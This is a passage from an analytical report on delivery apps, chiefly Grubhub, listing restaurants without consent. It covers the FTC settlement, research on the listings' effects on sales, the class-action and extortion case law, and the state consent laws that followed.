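Grubhub's executives described the practice as closer to a free trial. In February 2020 Matt Maloney, its founder and chief executive, told investors that non-partnered restaurants often wanted to see how much they could sell as partners and ended up signing. The marketing plan partly supports Maloney, because it relied on extra sales to hook the restaurants. If a restaurant signs because it likes the orders, it is paying for *v*, the value of the service, and there is no pressure in the sense used here. The salespeople's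 warning is harder to classify. It was fair where Grubhub had brought in new diners, but where Grubhub had diverted the restaurant's own customers, the salespeople were warning the restaurant that it might lose business it had before Grubhub listed it.

The free-trial explanation does not account for why it was so hard for restaurants to leave. According to the FTC, Grubhub designed its removal process to have the right amount of "friction" to keep restaurants listed or get them to sign up. Only "friction" is a quotation, and the rest is the agencies' interpretation. The transfers to the sales team are stronger evidence, because staff were required to make them and saving money does not explain them.

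Even so, an employee's summary of the removal policy suggests a different motive: "Not good necessarily but the company goal was supply." Slow removals kept the selection large, which helped Grubhub even if nobody thought of them as a sales tool. Grubhub may have had both motives.

The complaint shows that restaurants bore a cost, and that Grubhub knew about it and benefited from the listings. It offers weaker evidence that anyone wanted restaurants to suffer so that they would sign. It also does not give the number that signed, or how many did so to end the trouble, so how much of Grubhub's gain came from pressure is unknown. Maloney told investors that the listings had not much affected Grubhub's ability to sign up partners. That could mean that restaurants' anger did no damage, or that the pressure achieved little.

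### Why Grubhub copied a practice it disliked

In the letter announcing the expansion, Grubhub called non-partnered listings "the wrong long-term answer for diners, restaurants and shareholders". It wrote that they were expensive for everyone and "rife with operational challenges", but also "extremely efficient and cheap" to add. Grubhub had tried such listings before and found that they led to slower deliveries and worse service.

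Grubhub went back to listing restaurants without asking because of its rivals. Its orders were growing by 10% a year, at the low end of what its executives had expected, and they blamed competition for more than three percentage points of lost growth. More and more new diners had already used another app. The executives believed that people chose an app mainly because it had the restaurants they wanted. Rivals that listed restaurants without asking had more of them, and the executives wrote that "speed is paramount."

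DoorDash led the market with 35% of spending in January 2020, according to an estimate that the research firm Edison Trends gave to Restaurant Dive. Uber Eats had 28.8%, and Grubhub had 21.7%, down from 23.5% in September. Uber Eats had also begun adding non-partnered restaurants in the last quarter of 2019. Selection matters this much because a diner who switches apps to order from a particular pizzeria may order sushi on the new app the following week. The first app then loses business for its partner sushi restaurants too.

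Rivalry can push two companies into a practice both dislike. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two apps each earn $10 million a month. Listing restaurants without asking costs an app $1 million in refunds and support. If only one app does it, it takes $3 million of profit from the other.

| One app's monthly profit | Rival lists without asking | Rival asks first |
|---|---|---|
| App lists without asking | $9 million | $12 million |
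| App asks first | $7 million | $10 million |

Each app earns more by listing restaurants without asking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore do it, and each earns $9 million instead of the $10 million it would have earned if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The restaurants' losses do not appear in the table, so they affect neither company's decision.

Grubhub's account fits this pattern fairly well. Its executives told shareholders that they had considered cutting back, and were confident that they could then earn more than $2 per order in 2020, measured before interest, tax and depreciation. The latest figure was $1.28, and they expected it to fall as they spent on restaurant selection, discounts and loyalty schemes. They chose lower profits because they feared losing diners. By January Grubhub had more than doubled its selection, but its market share had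 still slipped, although Edison Trends' founder, Hetal Pandya, thought it had basically held its ground. According to the complaint, Grubhub had passed DoorDash in number of restaurants by early 2020.

Blaming rivals is also a convenient explanation to give investors, and it excuses only part of what Grubhub did. Competition can explain why Grubhub added the restaurants and why it was slow to remove them, since every removal reduced the selection. It does less to explain why calls from restaurants asking to be removed went to salespeople, because Grubhub would have wanted new partners even without DoorDash.

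An app that stopped listing restaurants without permission would have lost diners to the apps that continued. A law binding every app would have removed that risk, so Grubhub's executives should have welcomed one if they meant what they wrote about the long term. Several states later passed such laws.

### The pizzas that DoorDash sold at a loss

DoorDash was listing restaurants without asking before Grubhub's big expansion. In March 2019 a friend of Ranjan Roy, who writes the newsletter *Margins*, found that DoorDash was offering delivery from his takeaway-only pizzeria. Gizmodo's *DoorDash 'Pizza Arbitrage' Shows the FUBAR Economics of Delivery Apps* retells Roy's account. Customers phoned to complain about wrong orders and cold pizzas, though the owner had not known anyone was delivering them. Gruber (2020) added that DoorDash had registered a phone number with Google under the restaurant's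 name. Its drivers lacked proper pizza bags, and the pizzeria's staff lost time answering complaints and saw bad reviews on Yelp. The FTC later described nearly the same costs at Grubhub.

The owner also noticed that DoorDash was charging diners $16 for a pizza that cost $24 in his shop, and paying him the full $24. Roy, who had worked on Wall Street, saw a chance for arbitrage, or profiting from the price difference. The owner ordered ten of his own pizzas for $160, and a DoorDash driver paid the restaurant $240 for them. After the cost of making the pizzas, that left a profit of $10. When they tried again with only dough in the boxes, the profit rose to $75. They repeated the trick several times without DoorDash catching on.

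Roy thought the low price might be part of a "demand test", in which DoorDash would sell a restaurant's food without charging for delivery, then show the owner the sales and offer a contract. That would resemble Grubhub's plan to build up orders before negotiating. But a mistake would also explain why a $24 speciality pizza was listed at the $16 price of a plain one. Roy later leaned towards that explanation, writing in *Doordash and societal arbitrage* (2020) of "an erroneously scraped menu price", one that software had copied wrongly from the restaurant's website. By then, DoorDash had told prospective investors of a "material weakness" in its financial controls. It had not commented on the pizza story when Techdirt's *The Great Pizza Arbitrage Scheme Of 2020* appeared.

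One story from an owner's friend cannot show how common any of this was. It does show that careless listing can cost the deployer money, though the loss apparently did not make this company more careful. An $8 loss on a pizza is hard to notice at a company that lost as much as $450 million in 2019 while investors kept funding it. The $8 also did not make up for the burden on the pizzeria, since the owner profited only by placing fake orders.

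### The settlement and what has happened since

Illinois began its investigation after dozens of consumer complaints, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul, FTC Announce $25 Million Settlement With Grubhub* (2024). By the settlement, the case also covered hidden delivery fees, frozen gift-card balances and inflated claims about drivers' pay. The FTC said Grubhub was still listing restaurants without their consent and had shown no sign of stopping, five years after the company called the practice the wrong long-term answer.

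Under the settlement, Grubhub agreed to list restaurants only with their consent. The judgment was for $140 million, but the FTC suspended all but $25 million because Grubhub could not pay the full amount. Grubhub would owe the rest immediately if it had misstated its finances. Of the $25 million, $24.8 million was for restitution and $200,000 was for consumer education in Illinois (Fortune, 2024). All five FTC commissioners voted to bring the case and settle it, though two disagreed with parts of it.

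The restitution has gone to victims other than the restaurants. In August 2026 the FTC announced 640,038 payments to drivers and diners, totalling more than $23.8 million and averaging about $37. Restaurant Dive found the announcement unclear, since different passages named drivers and diners, drivers alone, or "affected consumers". None of these descriptions mentioned restaurants, and neither did the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Distribution of Settlement Funds to Drivers and Customers* (2026).

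Restaurants had to bring their own class action, which Grubhub agreed in May 2025 to settle for $7.15 million while denying wrongdoing, according to Open Class Actions' *Grubhub $7.15 Million Class Action Settlement*. Divided across the 325,000 listings at the peak, the settlement comes to $22 per restaurant before lawyers' fees, about what Grubhub collected from diners on two non-partnered orders.

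Chicago announced another settlement on December 2, 2026. Grubhub is to pay $17.5 million, with $9.5 million going to restaurants, $4 million to diners as credits and $4 million to the city for its costs (Fast Casual, *Grubhub Chicago settlement*, 2026). It is unclear how much of the restaurants' share, if any, is compensation for listing them without asking.

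## What unrequested listing did to restaurants' sales

Mayya and Li (2025), in *Growing Platforms by Adding Complementors Without a Contract*, measured sales at thousands of listed restaurants, whether or not they had complained, and found that sales rose. This is the strongest evidence that a company can do business with firms that never agreed to it and leave them better off. The restaurants in the FTC's complaint had written to Grubhub, hired lawyers or gone to reporters. Owners who liked the extra orders, or never noticed them, had no reason to do any of this, so complaints cannot show how listing affected the average restaurant.

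The idea came from a takeaway meal. One of the two thanked a restaurant owner he knew for joining a delivery app, and the owner had no idea the restaurant was on it, Mayya and Li recall in *What Happens When Platforms Add Suppliers Who Never Signed Up?*

### How the study isolated the effect of a listing

Comparing restaurants that join an app with restaurants that don't is usually misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways, such as how much takeout they already sell. Grubhub's mass listing in late 2019 largely avoided this problem because the restaurants did not choose to be listed. About a year later, California banned the practice and Grubhub had to remove its listings there. Mayya and Li could therefore study the effects of both adding and removing a listing.

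Mayya and Li collected records on 115,889 restaurants in California, Oregon and Washington. Grubhub had 36,749 of them as partners and listed another 27,966 that were not partners. The rest were never on Grubhub. Grubhub supplied the dates on which it added each restaurant, and SafeGraph, which collects location data from about 35 million phones, supplied visit counts. Mayya and Li counted any visit of under ten minutes as takeout, whether a customer or a driver collected the food, and scaled the counts up to the local population. Visa supplied card sales for only some of the transactions.

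Each month, the researchers paired newly listed restaurants with similar ones that were never on Grubhub, in the same postal area and the same category of food, which gave them 7,000 pairs. They then compared the changes within each pair, a method called difference-in-differences. If monthly visits rose by 60 at a listed taqueria and by 20 at its unlisted match, they would attribute 40 of the added visits to the listing.

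### More visits, mostly at busy restaurants

A listing brought a restaurant about 41 more takeout visits a month than its matched counterpart got. Mayya and Li multiplied that by $34.37, the average American delivery order in 2022, to get $1,410 a month in added sales. They did the same calculation for restaurants that were already partners when Grubhub listed a non-partnered restaurant nearby, and for both groups in California after the ban. The card figures for the ban come from the appendix to Mayya and Li's 2024 draft.

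| Change per restaurant per month | Takeout visits | Estimated revenue | Card sales in Visa's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-partnered, after listing | +41.0 | +$1,410 | +$49.50 |
| Partner, after non-partnered listings nearby | +70.7 | +$2,430 | +$104.60 |
| Non-partnered in California, after removal | −14.3 | −$492 | −$19.00 |
| Partner in California, after the removals | no clear change | none | −$11.50 |

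Mayya and Li call the listings "free advertising". A non-partnered restaurant received the full menu price, while a partner paid Grubhub 25–30% in commission and delivery charges. On $1,410 of orders a month, the non-partnered restaurant saved $350 to $420. Mayya and Li argue that partners gained too, because a wider selection drew more diners to the app, and some of them tried other restaurants.

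Independent restaurants gained about 55 visits. The estimate for chains was 50, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. In the card data, the chains' gain was about a third of the independents'.

The gains also varied widely. Mayya and Li divided the listed restaurants into four groups by their takeout trade in August 2019. Restaurants in the quietest group gained about 9 visits a month each, those in the next about 7, the third about 42 and the busiest about 123. If the groups were of similar size, the busiest quarter received two-thirds of the extra visits, while the quieter half gained around $250 to $300 a month each. The paper's summary that listing "benefits most restaurants" therefore goes further than its figures, which show a substantial average gain but a much smaller one for many restaurants.

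Mayya and Li attribute these differences to readiness, since restaurants already set up for takeout could turn the exposure into orders. But the busiest group may simply have gained a similar percentage on higher sales. Mayya and Li's other test of readiness is inconclusive. Restaurants whose Yelp pages offered pickup or delivery gained. The estimate for the others was higher, but too imprecise to be evidence either way.

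### Why $1,410 is probably too high

If the 150,000 restaurants that Grubhub added in late 2019 had each received 41 orders a month through the app, they would have made up about 40% of all Grubhub's orders. Grubhub put their share in the low single digits. Orders from these restaurants may have grown in 2020, and some diners may have found a restaurant on the app and then gone there in person. But someone who walks in for a sandwich spends less than $34.37, the price of a delivery order. The percentage gain is better supported than the dollar figure, since the phone and card data both show a gain of roughly 3–5%.

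Even the percentage is reliable only if the matched unlisted restaurants are a fair comparison. Grubhub listed restaurants whose menus it could find online, so those it left out were more likely to have no online menu. This would have mattered little in 2019, but the data run to March 2021, and when the pandemic closed dining rooms, a restaurant with its menu online was better placed to switch to takeout, with or without Grubhub. Matching on earlier visits cannot remove a difference that only began to matter later. Mayya and Li also assigned fake listings at random to restaurants that were never on Grubhub, and found no effect. This shows that the method does not produce gains from noise, but it cannot rule out bias from the difference in menus, because the fake listings did not depend on whether a restaurant had its menu online.

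Evidence from before the pandemic partly answers the objection. Li and Wang (2024), in *On-Demand Delivery Platforms and Restaurant Sales*, studied the Chicago area in 2019. Zhuoxin Li worked on both papers. Restaurants that joined a delivery platform had 3.8% more takeout visits, close to the later estimate. The effect was not significantly different for the 239 restaurants that a platform had added without notice, but that group is too small to distinguish a gain of almost nothing from one of about 20%.

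In phone data, a diverted order can also look like a new one. When a pizzeria delivers with its own drivers, the customer never enters the shop. If the same customer orders the same pizza through Grubhub instead, a Grubhub driver comes in for a few minutes, and the phone data may show an extra takeout visit even though the pizzeria has sold nothing extra. This error would be largest at busy takeout restaurants, where Mayya and Li found the largest gains and thought in-house delivery was likely. The card data are a useful check because they should include the pizzeria's own delivery sales, and card sales still rose. But a customer who used to pay in cash would still show up as a new card sale, since Grubhub's drivers paid by card.

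Some of the gains may also have come from other restaurants. If ten diners who would have collected dinner from the unlisted taqueria order from the listed one instead, the gap between the two widens by twenty visits, although the listed taqueria has gained only ten and their combined visits have not changed. The appendix to the 2024 draft suggests that something like this may have happened to partners' rivals. Each additional non-partnered listing nearby was associated with about 1.3 fewer takeout visits a month at restaurants that were never on Grubhub, and only about 0.4 more at partners. Roughly three-quarters of the partners' apparent gain was therefore a fall at the restaurants they were compared with.

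Mayya and Li do not draw this conclusion, and there is another possible explanation. Grubhub listed the most restaurants in dense areas, which the pandemic may have hit hardest. If diversion is the right explanation, the unlisted restaurants were also non-customers who bore a cost. Their outside option got worse because other restaurants were on the app, as in Segal's model, and they had no listing, even an unwanted one, to offset the loss.

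The California ban provides a separate check on the estimate that a listing added 41 visits. Losing the listing should have removed about as many, but restaurants lost only 14. Mayya and Li think that diners who had discovered a restaurant through Grubhub kept going back. That is reasonable, but the loss could also be smaller because the original 41 included gains unrelated to Grubhub. When Mayya and Li measured the change in percentage terms, one version showed a fall of about 2% and another showed none. Their later claim that "delisting hurt everyone" is too strong, because chains showed no loss and partners as a group had no clear fall in visits.

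### What sales figures leave out

If a restaurant keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for ingredients, packaging and wages, the average gain of $1,410 leaves about $420 a month. At a restaurant in the quieter half, the seven to nine extra orders leave $75 to $90, and two orders that a driver's card failed to pay for would cancel most of that. The phone data count visits whether or not the driver paid. The card data count only payments, so unpaid orders did not cancel out the extra revenue on average, but neither source records cash refunds or the time staff spent on calls and complaints.

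The figures include damage to reputation only to the extent that bad reviews reduced sales before March 2021. Mayya and Li acknowledge that too many takeout orders may disrupt dine-in service. This would do the most harm to restaurants that were already full.

Some costs fall on businesses outside the study. In *Should Policymakers be Involved?* (2023), a survey of small local delivery platforms in the United States, one operator complained that restaurants it had exclusive deals with kept appearing on the national apps. These restaurants may sell more as a result, but the local platform loses the exclusivity it negotiated.

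Unrequested listing also overrode owners who had decided against delivery, perhaps because their food travels badly. Extra sales make up for this only if the owner thinks they do. Mayya and Li object to California's ban partly because it took away a choice, since some restaurants may have liked being on Grubhub without paying commission. But Grubhub had not offered restaurants that choice, and Mayya and Li do not defend how it acted. They recommend that platforms give restaurants ample notice and let them opt in or out, with rules on who is liable when an order goes wrong.

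### A free listing is a reason not to sign

If listing helped restaurants on average, it gave them less reason to become partners. For a restaurant that earns $420 a month from a free listing, the burden of staying out, *b* in the joining condition, is −$420. It will sign only if a contract is worth at least $420 a month more than it costs. Pressure to join could still have worked on the restaurants that listing hurt most, but the average restaurant would already have been getting for free what Grubhub's sales team was trying to sell.

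Few of the restaurants that Grubhub listed without asking appear to have become partners during the study. Mayya and Li dropped those that did, and wrote in a footnote that they were 1.8% of the restaurants "in our sample". If the sample means non-partnered restaurants, fewer than one in fifty signed. If it means all 115,889 restaurants, nearly 2,100 signed, or about 7% of those Grubhub had listed. Both figures are low compared with Maloney's remark to investors that these restaurants often ended up signing, though California's ban cut the period short in the largest of the three states. Low conversion suggests that Grubhub gained mostly from a wider selection for diners, and any extra commission from partners, rather than from restaurants signing to escape a nuisance.

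Dropping the restaurants that signed may also have skewed the results, though it isn't clear in which direction. If they were the ones that had gained most, the study understates the average gain. If they signed because the orders were causing so much trouble, the study leaves out some of the restaurants that listing hurt most.

### The FTC's claim and the evidence on closures

The FTC alleged that Grubhub had conceded the benefits of its practice were "nearly nonexistent", and that the only one was Grubhub's own ability to add restaurants quickly and cheaply. The agency had a legal reason to put the benefits as low as it could, because under American law a practice is unfair only if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The FTC's own evidence partly contradicts the claim, because a plan to hook restaurants on "incremental online business" makes sense only if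 there was some. The complaint also alleged that partners lost business to non-partnered restaurants on the same app, while Mayya and Li found that partners gained.

Mayya and Li's study makes it hard to believe that the benefits were close to zero for every restaurant. But it does not refute the FTC's account of the harm, since average sales could rise even while some restaurants went unpaid for meals and had their removal requests ignored. Grubhub's part in the study is a smaller worry than it might seem, because the company supplied the listing dates, while the data on visits and sales came from SafeGraph and Visa.

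Other research suggests that a gain for restaurants on an app need not be a gain for restaurants in general. Raj and Eggers, who summarise their work in Platform Papers' *When Delivery Comes to Town*, followed more than 750,000 American restaurants from 2012 to 2018. In cities where delivery platforms spread further, more restaurants closed, trade became concentrated in fewer businesses, and restaurants as a group earned no more. Raj and Eggers blame commissions, which cut into thin margins, and competition, because a diner with an app can choose from far more places than those nearby. Non-partnered restaurants paid no commission but still faced the added competition. The study ends before Grubhub's mass listing and reports an association between platforms and closures, so it cannot show what unrequested listing did. However, its findings make it more plausible that some of the gains Mayya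 and Li measured came at the expense of other restaurants.

The findings on independents also conflict. Li and Wang found that fast-food chains gained most from joining a platform, because diners compare prices on an app and chains are cheaper. Takeout visits rose 9.4% at fast-food chains and 2.4% at independents. Independents sold 2.5% less takeout through their own channels, and their takeout revenue after commission did not change, but they still gained 2.6% overall because more customers dined in. Mayya and Li found that independents gained more than chains. The missing commission cannot explain the difference, since both studies found their pattern in the number of visits. Until somebody explains it, the claim that unrequested listing mainly helps small restaurants rests on one study.

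### Data that would settle the question

Mayya and Li suggest an experiment in which a platform lists restaurants at random and lets them opt out. This would remove the doubt about online menus. Choosing whole neighbourhoods at random instead of single restaurants would work better, because researchers could then see whether unlisted restaurants lost the sales that listed ones gained.

Studies of unrequested listing should measure restaurants' profit. That requires the restaurants' own accounts, including cash sales, in-house deliveries, refunds and hours worked, and the platform's records of cancelled orders and failed payments. Grubhub should already have many of those platform records, along with restaurants' requests for removal. If the restaurants that asked to leave had gained as much in sales as those that stayed, the sales figures must leave out something that owners cared about.

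The most direct test would be to ask owners how much they would pay to keep or remove an unrequested listing, with a real chance that the researchers would act on the answer. Bursztyn and colleagues used the same method with students. Each answer would reflect the combined effect of the extra orders, cold food, bad reviews and loss of control, and the average would show whether the typical non-customer gained or lost from being listed.

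## From lawsuits to laws requiring a restaurant's agreement

When Grubhub began listing restaurants in bulk without their permission in 2019, no law specifically addressed the practice. A restaurant could sue over its trademark, hope that a regulator stepped in, or allege extortion. Each route required proof of something besides the lack of permission, such as a confused diner or an unlawful threat. In 2021 California made acting without permission unlawful in itself, and several other states have since done the same.

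### Suing over a name

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, forbids using another business's name in a way likely to make customers think the two are connected. In an early attempt to use trademark law against a delivery app, the burger chain In-N-Out sued DoorDash in November 2015, alleging trademark infringement and unfair competition (Jennings, 2015, *In-N-Out sues DoorDash for delivery without permission*). In-N-Out told the court that it had written to DoorDash in April 2014, 19 months earlier, asking it to stop (QSRweb, 2015). On the day of the filing, a DoorDash spokesperson said the company was happy to take down any restaurant that asked, according to Business Insider's *No animal fries to your front door*. If In-N-Out's account is right, even a chain with lawyers had been unable to get DoorDash to stop by asking.

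Trademark scholars doubted the claim. Mark Lemley called it "somewhat dubious" in a comment that Stanford Law School's *What's Their Beef?* (2015) summarises. DoorDash was delivering real In-N-Out burgers, and trademark law generally lets people resell genuine goods under their real name. In-N-Out argued that it had no control over delivery times, food temperature or how drivers handled the food. Eric Goldman, another trademark scholar, thought this was overreaching because most people know that delivered food tastes worse, but he added in MediaPost's *In-N-Out Sues DoorDash Delivery Service* that the case could depend on how well DoorDash informed its customers.

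Goldman's point about information shows why trademark law protects non-customers poorly. Trademark claims depend on what diners believe, so an app that printed "not affiliated with this restaurant" beside every listing would have a good defence, even if its drivers kept arriving with payment cards that did not work.

Grubhub printed no such label, which gave restaurants a stronger case. In October 2020 two restaurants, from North Carolina and California, sued in Chicago on behalf of every restaurant Grubhub had listed without permission. In *Lynn Scott v. Grubhub*, they argued that diners who saw a restaurant's name and logo would assume the restaurant had agreed. The original complaint, which appears in Gibbs Law Group's *Grubhub Class Action Lawsuit*, also alleged that Grubhub used the harm to force restaurants into unwanted partnerships. The Lanham Act does not make such pressure a separate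 wrong.

### Why the class action took five and a half years

A competing lawsuit delayed *Lynn Scott*, as Ervin Cohen & Jessup's *Proposed Grubhub False Advertising Settlement Challenged by Plaintiffs in Competing Lawsuit* explains. In May 2020 Freshcraft, a Colorado restaurant, had accused Grubhub of showing restaurants that had not signed with it as closed, or as not taking online orders, to steer diners to its partners. Early in 2021 Freshcraft and Grubhub agreed on a settlement covering restaurants across the country. Grubhub then persuaded the Illinois court to pause *Lynn Scott* until the Colorado case was over.

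The Colorado deal offered restaurants no money. Grubhub would add a disclaimer to each page and open a self-help page where owners could claim a listing and ask for changes or removal. In return, restaurants could still claim damages but would give up their right to a court order under the Lanham Act, the remedy that could have ended the practice. Gibbs Law Group (2021), which represented the *Lynn Scott* restaurants, objected that Grubhub could keep listing restaurants without consent and leave them to find the pages and ask for removal. It filed statements from more than 20 owners. The settlement would have given court approval to an opt-out system while restaurants were complaining that Grubhub ignored opt-out requests.

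In July 2022 the Colorado judge declined to give the deal preliminary approval. The *Lynn Scott* restaurants asked to resume their own case the next month, and the Illinois judge refused, according to Law360. Gibbs Mura's *Grubhub Fraudulent Restaurant Listing Lawsuit* reports that the two sides reached an agreement only in May 2025 and that the court gave final approval on April 15, 2026, more than five years after California's ban.

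The settlement paid $7,154,586. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers every business whose name or logo appeared without a contract on Grubhub or its sister sites between January 2019 and April 2024. Members who did not opt out gave up all claims over being added without permission. Legal Newsline reported that each valid claim would bring $50 plus a share based on how long the listing had been up. The lawyers expected a median payment of $685 if 1% of the class claimed and $80 if 10% did. They planned to ask for up to a third of the fund in fees.

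Paying by time listed is simple, but a café that received one order a month would get as much as a pizzeria that made dozens of meals without being paid. The total was also too small to discourage the practice. Grubhub paid about $22 per listing, or under $2 a month if the average listing stayed up for a year, while burdening an outside restaurant was worth about $18 a month to the platform in the worked example.

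The settlement also ended the best chance so far of learning how many restaurants signed with Grubhub to escape the trouble. The plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed more than 90,000 pages of Grubhub's documents, along with its profit, order and sales data, but had taken only one deposition. A trial would have made some of this evidence public.

### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC does not need to show a confused diner. Under the federal law it enforces, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

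- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

This fits a burden on non-customers much better than trademark law does, because it depends on harm and on whether the victim could avoid it. The FTC had good evidence on both points. Restaurants had lost meals and customers, and they could hardly avoid a listing that they did not know about and that Grubhub was slow to remove.

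The case was weakest in comparing the injuries with the benefits. A court would have had to weigh the injuries against Mayya and Li's finding that average sales rose. In its count on restaurant listings, the FTC also replaced the word "consumers" with "restaurants" throughout. This let restaurants count as victims, which a judge might have questioned, and left out what diners gained from a wider choice. Diners paid for that choice through higher fees, so including them might not have changed the result. Grubhub settled, so no judge had to decide these questions.

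The same count covers both listing restaurants without consent and handling their orders badly. The FTC did not claim that listing alone was unfair. This theory would be harder to use against a deployer that listed businesses without asking but paid them reliably and got the orders right, even if the owners objected just as strongly.

The FTC also relied on its Impersonation Rule, which prohibits posing as a business or misrepresenting a connection with one. It argued that a listing implies a connection, so Grubhub broke the rule each time it listed a restaurant that had not agreed. The rule makes it easier for the FTC to recover money for victims, but it took effect only in April 2024, more than four years after the mass listing. Like trademark law, the rule concerns false impressions, which a clear label could correct.

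Only one of the FTC's counts, for unfair competition, mentioned the sales pressure. The FTC based that count partly on Grubhub's use of removal requests to coerce restaurants into signing, and argued that such tactics made it infeasible for honest companies to compete. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the count, as Gordon and McKennie recount. Ferguson saw no facts in the complaint showing that the deception had affected competition. He had a point, since DoorDash and Uber Eats were also listing restaurants without asking, and a tactic that every large rival uses gives none of them much advantage over the others. It could still have hurt small delivery services that asked first.

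The settlement went further than the unfairness count. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) permanently bars Grubhub from advertising or selling anything from a restaurant, or showing its menu or landing page, without the restaurant's agreement. The ban also covers perishable goods from any other unaffiliated seller, including grocers and alcohol stores. Grubhub neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order binds only Grubhub and those acting with it, so DoorDash and Uber Eats remained subject only to general law and any laws the states had passed.

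### Why selling relief is rarely extortion

American courts define extortion much more narrowly than a restaurant owner would after a request for removal ends in a sales pitch. In *Levitt v. Yelp*, a federal appeals court ruled on small businesses' accusation that the review site Yelp used its ratings to sell advertising, which cost $300 to $1,200 a month. Businesses could not opt out of being listed.

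Tracy Chan, a dentist, turned down Yelp's offer of advertising and alleged that nine five-star reviews disappeared within three days, cutting the practice's rating from five stars to three. Chan then bought advertising for fear of losing more reviews, and the rating rose to four within days. Boris Levitt, a furniture restorer, also alleged losing a star after declining to advertise.

In *Boris Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (Berzon, 2014), the court assumed that Yelp had manipulated the reviews and still found no extortion. The business owners had to show either that they had a pre-existing right to be free of the threatened harm or that Yelp had no right to charge for its service. They could show neither, because no law or contract obliged Yelp to display good reviews and nobody had alleged that the advertising was worthless. Yelp could lawfully threaten to do anything it could lawfully do, so the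 pressure was at most "hard bargaining". The owners had also alleged that Yelp wrote some bad reviews itself, but the court found too few facts to make this plausible.

Under extortion law, a company may charge for relief from *b*, the burden of staying out, if it was legally free to impose *b* and what it sold had some value. The share of the fee that comes from *b* does not matter. In the worked example, the 200 members that were worse off because the platform existed would have no claim as long as the calls were lawful.

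The reasoning closely fits Grubhub's sales calls. Its staff warned restaurants that they could lose the business they had gained on the platform if they left, and a company may generally withdraw a benefit it provides. Some of that business may have come from customers the restaurant already had, but a restaurant has no legal right to its customers' loyalty.

The ruling applied only federal and Californian extortion law, and Berzon noted that nobody had alleged a direct threat and that other legal claims might cover such conduct. More usefully for restaurants, the court's test depends on legal rights, which a legislature can create. If a state forbids listing a restaurant without its agreement, the restaurant has a right not to be listed. Under the court's reasoning, a platform that offered to end an illegal listing in return for a contract would be in a much weaker position than Yelp was.

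### What the state laws require

California acted early, and its Fair Food Delivery Act (AB 2149) took effect on January 1, 2021. The Los Angeles Times article *App-based food delivery companies must work with restaurants under new California law* quoted Andrew Muñoz, who had ordered from an unapproved Grubhub listing for his own barbecue business and never received the food. He complained that such listings gave owners one more thing to worry about.

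The case for the bill in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2149* (2020) was partly that restaurants like his needed protection and partly that restaurants with contracts had to compete on the same app against restaurants that paid no commission. The evidence for the second reason is weaker, because Mayya and Li later found that sales at restaurants with contracts had risen when Grubhub added restaurants that paid no commission.

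The original law, reproduced in Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 22599* (2022), was a single sentence. It required a platform to have a restaurant's agreement before arranging a delivery, but set no deadline for removing a restaurant and no penalty of its own. Public authorities can seek penalties through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as a violation. The business owners used the same statute against Yelp. The Digital Restaurant Association sponsored a 2024 bill to amend the act, and technology groups were among the bill's opponents, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1490*. The current text, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22599* (2025), gives a platform three business days to remove a restaurant that asks, unless a contract provides otherwise.

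Later laws differ mainly in what they count as a violation and who can act on it. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Third-party food delivery agreements* (2022), the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-1056*, and the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to food delivery platforms* (2024).

| State | What needs the restaurant's agreement | Deadline for removal | Penalty | Who may act |
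|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Arranging a delivery | 3 business days after a request | None in the section; penalties under the Unfair Competition Law | Public authorities; businesses may sue under the same law |
| New York | Listing, advertising, promoting or selling its food on the platform, or arranging delivery | None | Up to $1,000 for each restaurant, each day | The restaurant, for damages, penalties and a court order |
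| Illinois | Using its name, likeness or trademark; taking or arranging orders | None | Actual damages or up to $5,000, whichever is greater, and possibly punitive damages | The business |
| Florida | Taking and arranging orders for delivery or pickup | 10 days after a request | Up to $1,000 per offence, and each day may count separately, after 7 business days to cure | The state's hotel and restaurant regulator |

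Other places have shorter rules. Since October 2021, Rhode Island has required a delivery service to get a restaurant's written consent before taking orders and arranging delivery, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Merchant consent* (2021). New York City requires an app to have a licence and a written agreement with a restaurant before listing it, according to the city's *Restaurants Using Delivery Apps*. Monroe County, in north-west New York State, also requires a written agreement, and platforms there must remove a restaurant within five days of its request, as National Law Review's *Food Fairness Act* reports.

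### Which step each law breaks

Grubhub listed restaurants, was slow to take the listings down, and used removal requests to sell contracts. A law that stops the listing also prevents the other two steps, but how well it works depends on its wording and the penalty for breaking it.

New York's law targets the listing most directly. A platform breaks the law by showing a restaurant's food without its agreement, even if nobody orders it, and a listing that stays up for 30 days can cost the platform $30,000. In the worked example, where the burden is worth $18 a month, the platform would lose money if its chance of paying the full penalty were above about one in 1,700. Even slow and uncertain courts could make the chance that high. The daily penalty also takes the place of a removal deadline, since each day of delay can add another $1,000.

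Illinois also targets the listing, by restricting the use of the restaurant's name, and it lets restaurants win up to $5,000 without proving a loss. Most restaurants that Grubhub listed got so few unrequested orders that their provable losses were too small to justify a lawsuit, but the $5,000 makes suing worthwhile. If 1,431 restaurants each won the full amount, they would collect as much as the whole *Lynn Scott* settlement. The act also covers shops, because it defines merchants to include other retailers as well as restaurants and bars.

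California's original sentence applied only to arranging deliveries. It did not forbid a platform that arranged none to display a restaurant's menu or to show the restaurant as closed, the practice Freshcraft alleged. The removal rule fills part of this gap because it covers the restaurant's name, address, logo and menu, but it helps only owners who know about their page on the platform.

Florida's law looks the most complete but may be the easiest to evade. It requires a restaurant's express consent and removal within ten days, and it bars platforms from intentionally changing a restaurant's prices without an agreement. By July 2025, platforms also had to give restaurants a way to contact diners and answer reviews. But before the regulator can impose a penalty or go to court, it must send a written notice and give the platform seven business days to fix the violation. A platform that listed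 1,000 restaurants without asking would owe no penalty if it removed each one within a week of a notice. The law has no clause that denies repeat violators this chance to avoid a penalty.

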